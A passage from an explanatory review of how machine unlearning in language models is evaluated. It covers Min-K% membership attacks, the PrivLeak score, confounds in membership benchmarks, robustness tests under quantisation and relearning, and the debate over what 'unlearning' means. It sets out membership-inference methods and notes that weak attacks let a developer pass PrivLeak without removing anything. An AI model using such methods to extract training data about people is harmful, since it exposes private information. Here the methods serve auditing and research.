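None of these tests compares JensUn with a retrained model. A model trained without these facts would probably guess at many of the answers, so consistent "No idea" answers could reveal which facts the developer had removed.

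### Min-K% and the PrivLeak score

The most common membership attack in this literature is Min-K% Prob, which Weijia Shi and colleagues introduced for detecting pretraining data. Most words in a sentence are easy to predict, whether or not the model was trained on that sentence. The attack therefore averages the log probabilities of only the K% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities.

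For a ten-token sentence with K = 20, only the two least likely tokens count. If the model trained on the sentence, it might give them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, with an average logarithm of −1.96. If it did not, the probabilities might be 0.02 and 0.01, with an average logarithm of −4.26. The attack classifies the sentence as a member if the average is above a threshold. It is a population attack because it uses the same threshold for every sentence. A later version, Min-K%++, adjusts each token's probability for the probabilities the model assigns to the alternatives.

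Lee and colleagues turned the attack into a score called PrivLeak. They apply Min-K% to deleted passages and to held-out passages that no version of the model trained on, and calculate the AUC for each model. Their AUC runs in the opposite direction from usual. It is the probability that a randomly chosen deleted passage looks less familiar to the model than a randomly chosen held-out one. The score compares the unlearned model's AUC with the retrained model's:

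PrivLeak = 100 × [AUC(unlearned) − AUC(retrained)] / AUC(retrained).

On the news articles, the retrained model's AUC was 0.47. Suppose an unlearned model has an AUC of 0.20, so the deleted passages still look unusually familiar. PrivLeak is then 100 × (0.20 − 0.47)/0.47 ≈ −57, which indicates under-forgetting. If the AUC is instead 0.80, the deleted passages look unusually strange and PrivLeak is about +70, which indicates over-forgetting. The target is zero, and Lee and colleagues accept scores between −5 and 5.

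The table gives some of their results. The AUCs are calculated from the published scores, and the last column shows how well the model answers questions about the retain set.

| Model | PrivLeak | AUC | Retain-set questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −99.8 | 0.00 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 0.47 | 55.0 |
| Task vector | −99.8 | 0.00 | 55.8 |
| Gradient ascent, kept close to the original on the retain set | −96.1 | 0.02 | 44.8 |
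| Gradient ascent plus training on the retain set | 108.1 | 0.98 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 5.2 | 0.49 | 0.0 |

The task-vector method trains the model further on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. It had no visible effect here. The two methods that combine gradient ascent with protection for the retain set failed in opposite directions, and a score that rewarded every fall in membership would have ranked the second of these highest.

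Gradient ascent on its own gives the PrivLeak score closest to zero, but it left the model unable to answer any questions, so PrivLeak needs to be read with a measure of the model's usefulness. The sign of the score is also easy to misread. The published table labels a method that scored 109.6 as under-unlearning, although by the formula it over-forgot.

Opposite errors can also cancel in PrivLeak, as they did in the half-and-half forget set. If half of the deleted passages look more familiar than every held-out passage and the other half look less familiar than all of them, the AUC is exactly 0.5.

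*GROM* (2026) and *EvoMU* (2026) still report Min-K% for new unlearning methods, though *EvoMU* warns that the score can depend on how the evaluator splits the data and can vary widely between random samples.

### Attacks on pretraining data are weak

In MUSE, Min-K% separated the passages to be deleted from held-out ones almost perfectly before unlearning. That success depends on fine-tuning, as does the attack on PaLM 2 described earlier, but the newspaper's articles would more likely be in the pretraining data.

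Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran existing attacks on models with public pretraining data and found that the attacks barely beat guessing in most settings. They suggested two causes. A model is trained on each text only a few times among a vast number of others, so no single text affects it much. Members and non-members are also hard to tell apart, because a new article may share quotations and stock phrases with many articles in the training data.

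Those attacks were fairly simple, so a stronger one might have found more. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025), by Jamie Hayes and co-authors, tested this by adapting LiRA to pretrained language models, which required pretraining many reference models. The stronger attack succeeded, so pretraining can leave a detectable trace, but its success was limited under realistic training conditions. The strongest attacks are also impractical for the models people use most, because a developer that can't afford to retrain its largest model once can't train dozens of reference models of the same size.

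PrivLeak is easy to pass when the attack is weak, as is any test based on the gap to a retrained model. Suppose Min-K% gives an AUC of 0.48 on the original model and 0.50 on a retrained one. If the developer does nothing, PrivLeak is 100 × (0.48 − 0.50)/0.50 = −4, which is within the accepted range.

#### Dates and topics can fake success

An attack can also seem to work on pretraining data when it does not. Developers seldom publish lists of their training texts, so researchers have often used old texts as members and texts from after the model's release as non-members. The two groups then differ in date as well as membership, so an attack can score well just by telling older texts from newer ones.

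Suppose 30% of the newer articles mention an event that took place after the model's release, and none of the older ones do. A rule that classifies articles mentioning such an event as non-members and all others as members is right about all the older articles and 30% of the newer ones. If the two groups are the same size, the rule is 65% accurate without using the model. A difference in topic causes the same problem, for example if the members are mostly about sport and the non-members about finance.

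*SoK* (2024), a critical review of membership inference on language models, used a classifier based only on which words each text contained. The classifier could separate members from non-members in collections that researchers had put together after the model's release, so an attack's high score on such a collection is poor evidence that the model remembers anything.

MUSE avoids most of this on news by randomly dividing the articles among the forget, retain and held-out sets. PrivLeak also corrects for some differences between the groups, because those differences affect the retrained model too. The correction is imperfect because the score divides by the retrained model's AUC. A rise of 0.10 in the AUC gives a PrivLeak of 20 if the retrained model's AUC is 0.50, but 40 if a difference in dates has lowered it to 0.25. A developer who can't retrain the model can't make this correction.

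### Studies that test the scores themselves

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 measures of forgetting, including four membership attacks. It checked whether each measure separates models trained on the data from models never trained on it, and whether the measure's result holds after later changes to the model.

The first test used 400 questions and answers about invented authors. It compared 30 small Llama models trained on the facts in them, in varied forms such as biographies and reworded questions, with 30 trained on similar material without those facts. A measure's faithfulness is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen model from the first group a higher score for remembering than a randomly chosen model from the second.

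For the second test, they took about 400 unlearned models, kept those that were still useful and had, according to the measure, forgotten the data, and then changed these models in two ways.

One change was quantisation, which rounds a model's weights to save memory. Rounding can undo unlearning. For example, if an unlearning method lowers a weight from 0.62 to 0.58, rounding to one decimal place turns both values into 0.6. If the measure's score for remembering doubles after quantisation, the measure's robustness on that model is 0.5.

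The other change was relearning, in which the unlearned model and a model retrained without the forget set both train on that set. If the unlearned model's score rises twice as fast as the retrained model's, the robustness is again 0.5. A value of 1 means the unlearned model learns the data no faster than the retrained model does.

*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) applied similar tests to 13 measures on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The table compares the membership attacks in the two studies. LOSS uses the model's average loss on a text, zlib also accounts for how much a standard program can compress the text, and GradNorm uses how much training on the text would change the model's weights.

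| Attack | Text: faithfulness | Text: quantisation | Text: relearning | Images and text: faithfulness | Images and text: quantisation | Images and text: relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOSS | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| zlib | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Min-K% | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
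| GradNorm | – | – | – | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

In the text study, the membership attacks ranked seventh, tenth, eleventh and last of the 12 measures overall. They were good at identifying models that had learned the facts, but they often passed models that soon regained the knowledge. The best measure was extraction strength, which depends on how much of a text the model must be given before it can complete the rest. In the study of images and text, GradNorm ranked sixth of 13, Min-K% eleventh and Min-K%++ last. BLEU, which compares the wording of the model's answers with that of the correct answers, ranked first.

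The two studies disagree about quantisation, which disrupted the membership scores on text but hardly affected most of them on images and text. The weakness may depend on the model and the unlearning methods as much as on the attack. The unlearning method is also partly responsible for a low robustness value. If rounding the weights brings the knowledge back, a membership score that rises afterwards reflects a real change in the model. But evaluators want to know beforehand that the knowledge could return, and with other measures they would have rejected some of these models at the start.

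Neither study tested ZRF. The closest measure in *Open-MMUnlearning* is the JS distance between the model and one fine-tuned only on the retain set. Its faithfulness of 0.93 was the second highest of the 13 measures, but its robustness was below 0.70 on both tests. The divergence itself can evidently be informative when the reference is a retrained model.

#### Ranking unlearning methods with these scores

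Both studies also use membership attacks to compare unlearning methods. Dorna and colleagues give each method a forgetting score, for how little the model remembers afterward, and a privacy score, for how close its membership results are to a retrained model's. GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, had the best forgetting score of the eight methods, 0.97, and the worst privacy score, 0.003. The retrained model's forgetting score was only 0.31, so GradDiff's forgetting went far beyond what retraining produces.

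The privacy scores weren't used to tune the methods, because a developer in practice would have neither a retrained model nor a suitable held-out set. This is reasonable, but it means developers would have to choose their settings using the measures that reward overshooting.

*Open-MMUnlearning* reports a combined score for resisting membership attacks, where higher is meant to be better. The original model scored 0.812 and the model trained only on the retain set scored 0.799, so the model that had trained on the deleted data appears slightly safer than the one that had not. The best unlearning method scored 0.814. Because the two reference models are so close together and in the wrong order, the ranking of methods on this score means very little.

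### Related text that the scores miss

In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) test whether a measure gives the same result for the forget set as for other text that draws on the same knowledge. In their first experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 12 fantasy novels and their fan fiction, then unlearned one novel. The less a fan-fiction sentence resembled the novel in the model's internal representation, the more likely Min-K% was to classify the sentence as still remembered.

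They then automated the search for such text:

1. The evaluator fine-tunes the original model on the forget set.
2. The evaluator generates new sentences that this fine-tuned model finds more likely than the original model does, which suggests that they draw on what the forget set teaches.
3. The evaluator rewrites the sentences repeatedly to move them away from the forget set in the model's internal representation.
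4. The evaluator keeps those that are still fluent and still more likely after fine-tuning.

Jia and colleagues did this for three models and three forget sets (the novel, toxic online comments and texts about biological weapons), with two unlearning methods. They compared seven measures on the forget set and on the new sentences. In 61.1% of the 126 comparisons, the two average scores differed by more than half a standard deviation. For Min-K%, this happened in 11 of 18 cases, and in all 18 the new sentences looked more remembered than the forget set. The zlib attack often had the opposite error, and on the biological texts its scores always made the new sentences look more forgotten than the forget set.

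These sentences are deliberately extreme cases, so 61.1% is not an estimate of how often the measures fail on ordinary text. The comparison also lacks a retrained model, since Jia and colleagues consider retraining impractical. A model never trained on the novel might still predict some of the sentences easily because it was trained on other fantasy novels.

How to interpret the mismatch depends on the evaluator's aim. A high Min-K% score on the new sentences is a false alarm in a membership test, because those sentences were never in the training data. The same score may be a correct warning if the aim is for the model to lose everything it learned from the novel. Jia and colleagues pursue this second aim, which they call knowledge-level unlearning. Data-level unlearning instead tries to reproduce a model that never trained on the listed texts.

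### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for data-level unlearning. They consider the other goals important in practice, but they think using one word for all of them makes results impossible to interpret. They suggest separate names for making certain outputs less likely, scrambling the model's internal representations, replacing one answer with another, training the model to refuse, and filtering what goes in or out. By this standard, JensUn is a form of refusal training.

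One argument for defining forgetting as the removal of specific documents is that other goals, such as removing a fact, have no natural boundary. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, someone has to decide, as a matter of policy, whether it may still output "The Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France." Deleting a list of documents requires no such decision, because the right behaviour is whatever a model retrained without them would do.

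Another concern is that a model may keep abilities it learned from the deleted examples. Suppose a developer trained a model on worked mathematical solutions without permission and must now remove them. After unlearning, the model might fail on those problems but still use the skills it learned from them to solve many others. A membership test on the deleted solutions could do no better than chance even though the developer still benefits from the data. Under the retraining criterion, the model is allowed to keep the skill only if a model retrained without the solutions would also have it.

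According to Yoon and colleagues, the common benchmarks mix these goals. The benchmark of invented authors that Dorna and colleagues used was designed to compare models with a retrained model, but several later papers leave out the comparison and count wrong answers instead. MUSE compares membership results with a retrained model's, yet treats lower scores as better when it measures memorised text and facts. RWKU (facts about famous people) and WMDP (hazardous knowledge) have no retrained model, so Yoon and colleagues regard them as tests of suppression.

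The case for the broader use is that retraining often fails to deliver what people want. A developer who wants a model to stop explaining how to make a biological weapon gains little from deleting 1,000 documents if the same facts appear in thousands of others. A model retrained without those documents would meet the criterion perfectly and still be dangerous. Jia and colleagues make a similar point about copyright and safety, where the listed texts are often examples of something broader that the developer wants removed. In such cases, suppressing the outputs is a legitimate goal in itself, and it is not a fault for a method to suppress more than retraining would.

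The disagreement is smaller than it first appears, since both sides accept that the goals differ and need different tests. Separate names would help, because "unlearned" in a privacy notice suggests that the data no longer influences the model, which a trained refusal does not achieve. But reserving the word for removing the data's influence would not make that goal more useful to the person making the request. Someone whose phone number appears in one of the newspaper's articles may care only that the model never gives it out. If the number is also on another website, a model retrained without the articles might still reveal it, and a membership test on the articles would not detect this. The developer would need to ask the model for the number in many ways, as Singh and colleagues do with their historical facts.
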